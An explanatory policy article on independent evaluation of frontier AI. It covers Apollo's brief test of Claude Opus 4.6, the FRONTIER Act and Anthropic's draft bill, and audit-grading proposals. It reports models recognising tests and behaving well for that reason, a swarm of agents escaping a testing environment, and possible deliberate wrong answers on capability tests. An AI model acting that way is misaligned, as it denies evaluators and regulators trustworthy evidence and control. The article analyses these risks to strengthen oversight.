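Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document describing the model and its tests, shows that an outside evaluation may establish little. Apollo Research, a safety lab that studies deception by AI, had less than two weeks to evaluate the model before its release. It received an early version in late January and a second version soon afterwards.

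Apollo found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests. But the model often stated that it was probably being tested, so Apollo concluded that its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would behave when it did not suspect a test. Better experiments would have taken considerable time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. Anthropic published this outcome, including the warning that the tests should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

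| What Apollo could test directly | What such tests could not establish |
|---|---|
| How the early versions behaved in Apollo's scenarios | Whether the released version would behave the same way |
| How often the model mentioned that it might be in a test | How often it noticed a test without mentioning it |
| Whether egregious misbehaviour appeared in a short trial | Whether it would appear in long tasks or in Anthropic's own internal use |

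Readers have to rely on Anthropic's own tests and statements for everything in the second column. Apollo was right to withhold an assessment, and Anthropic's disclosure is more useful than a vague line about "external testing". But such a line might satisfy SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since both require only a summary of the extent of outside involvement.

Outside investigators may have even less to work with after an accident. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and infiltrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ben Snyder of the advocacy group Encode, quoted in StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), said that the outside researchers who investigated had only a few days and limited access to company information. Encode campaigns for compulsory evaluation, so it has an interest in stressing these limits.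 Still, investigators who cannot repeat an incident depend heavily on records, and a company that controls the records can choose which ones to show them.

### Two proposals for a federal law

No federal law requires outside evaluation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call.

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives in July. The bill would set two levels of outside checks. A large developer, with at least $1 billion in AI development spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework. The auditor would have to be competent but would not need a licence.

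A very large developer, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to respond to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the response was adequate.

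Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, also requires independent evaluators to examine developers and their models. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them.

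| | FRONTIER Act: audit | FRONTIER Act: verification | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider judges | Whether the developer follows its own framework | Whether its framework and safeguards are adequate | The developer's practices and models |
| Entry requirement | Demonstrated competence | A licence from the Commerce Department | Registration and self-certification |
| Who hires the outsider | The developer | The developer | The developer may pay |
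| How often | Every year | A report at least every six months | Periodically |
| Who can stop a dangerous model | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court |

Under either proposal, an evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must inform the government within 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act would then let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the model by emergency order. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would instead have to make its own case to a federal court, which would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider the harm of blocking the model, but Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft does not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

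The FRONTIER Act's criterion is also a problem because it treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits but has a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so a verifier who simply compared the two figures could approve the model. The bill requires Commerce to write minimum requirements for assessments, and Commerce could prevent this by making them stricter.

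The House Energy and Commerce Committee had not yet acted on the bill when LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* recorded its status.

### Whether evaluators should need a licence

Supporters' first argument for licensing is that evaluators need to be competent. Snyder wants evaluators to have the same technical background as company researchers, so that companies cannot run "circles around them". The FRONTIER Act would require applicants to submit their methods and their staff's qualifications for approval. StateScoop reports that New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would similarly require state-licensed "frontier examiners".

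They also argue that companies would otherwise choose lenient evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted by Hashim, expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". This worry is plausible, since X replaced the auditor that had criticised it under the Digital Services Act. With licensing, a lenient evaluator could lose its licence. The FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to revoke it if a model the evaluator had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

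Even with licensing, the developer would still choose and pay the verifier, much as under Anthropic's draft. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, except those involving wilful misconduct. This may attract more firms, but it leaves the threat of losing the licence as the main deterrent against poor verification.

The best argument against licensing is that few bodies can do this work. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an article by the organisation Fathom in the Washington Examiner, says that only "a few independent labs" are working on the problem and that the science is far from what serious oversight needs. Fathom supports licensing and says it developed the model behind the bill. But its description of the field suggests that officials would struggle to decide which methods deserve a licence. They might approve only familiar methods,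 or only the firms that are best at writing applications.

Approval could also be slow. The FRONTIER Act gives Commerce 180 days to write licensing rules, and the duty to hire a verifier starts a year after Commerce licenses the first verifier with capacity. Even if Commerce issued that licence the day the rules were ready, the duty would not begin until about 18 months after the law passed. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, raises the question of whether the office that issues licences would be ready. The EU had similar trouble when member states were late setting up notified bodies for high-risk systems.

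The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an industry objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier version of the bill. This objection is to required audits in general, so it would also apply to audits by unlicensed auditors.

Defenders of the FRONTIER Act think a market can solve the shortage. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects former AI engineers and insurance specialists to set up verification firms that would each build a track record. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, in which licensed private regulators compete to achieve goals set by the government. Anthropic's draft also relies on private evaluators but doesn't require them to be licensed.

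Anthropic has only partly answered its critics. A spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies" that the company had promoted since June (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and would change (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Cimino also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems. In these replies, neither he nor the spokesperson explained why evaluators should be able to certify themselves.

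A shortage of evaluators justifies temporary licences or simple registration at the start, but not the permanent ban on government standards in Anthropic's draft. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, so Illinois could not fill the gap with its own rules for auditors. The FRONTIER Act overrides many of the same laws, but lets Commerce update its requirements as the science improves. Hashim does credit Anthropic's draft with better provisions on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research.

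### Grading an evaluation

A law could require evaluators to disclose in each report how strong their evaluation was, in addition to deciding who may evaluate. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of AI companies. The lowest is a time-limited assessment, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

Ghanem and Al-Bander's independence scale is the first of three, each running from 0 to 3. The second covers whether the auditor relies on AI that shares components with the audited system, since such an AI may miss the same faults. The third covers whether anyone could have altered the evidence undetected. The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores, because one weak point is enough to produce an undeserved good result. An auditor appointed by a regulator still gets an overall grade of 0 if it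 relies on the company's own model to do the checking.

The second scale matters because evaluators increasingly use AI to read long records. If *n* AI reviewers make correlated mistakes, with a correlation of ρ between any two, they are worth only this many independent ones:

effective reviewers = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between judges. Buying reviewers from several vendors therefore provides fewer independent checks than there are reviewers.

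Apollo's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6 would score roughly as follows:

| Scale | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the evaluator | At most 2 | Apollo is a separate organisation, but Anthropic decided whether and when it got access |
| Shared AI components | 1 to 3 | People who check the results themselves count as 3; an undisclosed AI reviewer limits the score to 1 |
| Evidence | Probably 1 | Anthropic supplied the model, and the system card gives no independent proof of which version produced the answers |
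| **Overall** | **Probably 1** | The lowest score decides |

Ghanem and Al-Bander tentatively suggest a minimum score of 2 on every scale for high-risk systems. Anthropic could have reached it by signing each answer and recording it in a log that an outside witness monitors. This would have taken Apollo little time, but it would not have solved the problem that led Apollo to withhold its assessment.

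The protocol's separate statement of scope is the more useful part here. For each important record, the auditor states whether the observation was complete, which cases it came from and what the auditor left out. Apollo's trial was incomplete, so under this rule it could support conclusions only about the behaviour Apollo had seen. A regulator that adopted the grades without this statement could give a short, inconclusive test the same mark as a thorough one.

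### Models that recognise tests

Apollo's difficulty can affect any evaluator, however independent. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 300 chances to sabotage a task and it never does. If the model behaves the same way outside tests, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it sabotages fewer than about 1% of such tasks. Now suppose the model recognised 270 of the 300 as tests and behaved well for that reason. Only 30 are informative, and the limit rises to 9.5%:

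1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The evaluator does not know how many of the tests the model recognised as tests. Counting those in which the model mentions being tested gives only a minimum, since it may recognise a test without writing this down. If the model recognised all 300 tests, the evaluator has learned almost nothing about how it behaves outside them. Tests of dangerous knowledge have a related weakness, because a model that recognises them could deliberately give wrong answers.

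More realistic tests can help, but they take time to build, and Apollo had less than two weeks. Records of how the model behaves in real work also provide evidence, and the developer has the most of these records because it uses the model internally. The FRONTIER Act would let licensed verifiers demand them. Under the RAISE Act, the developer sends the state a confidential summary of its own assessment of risks from internal use, usually every three months, and no outsider has to check it.
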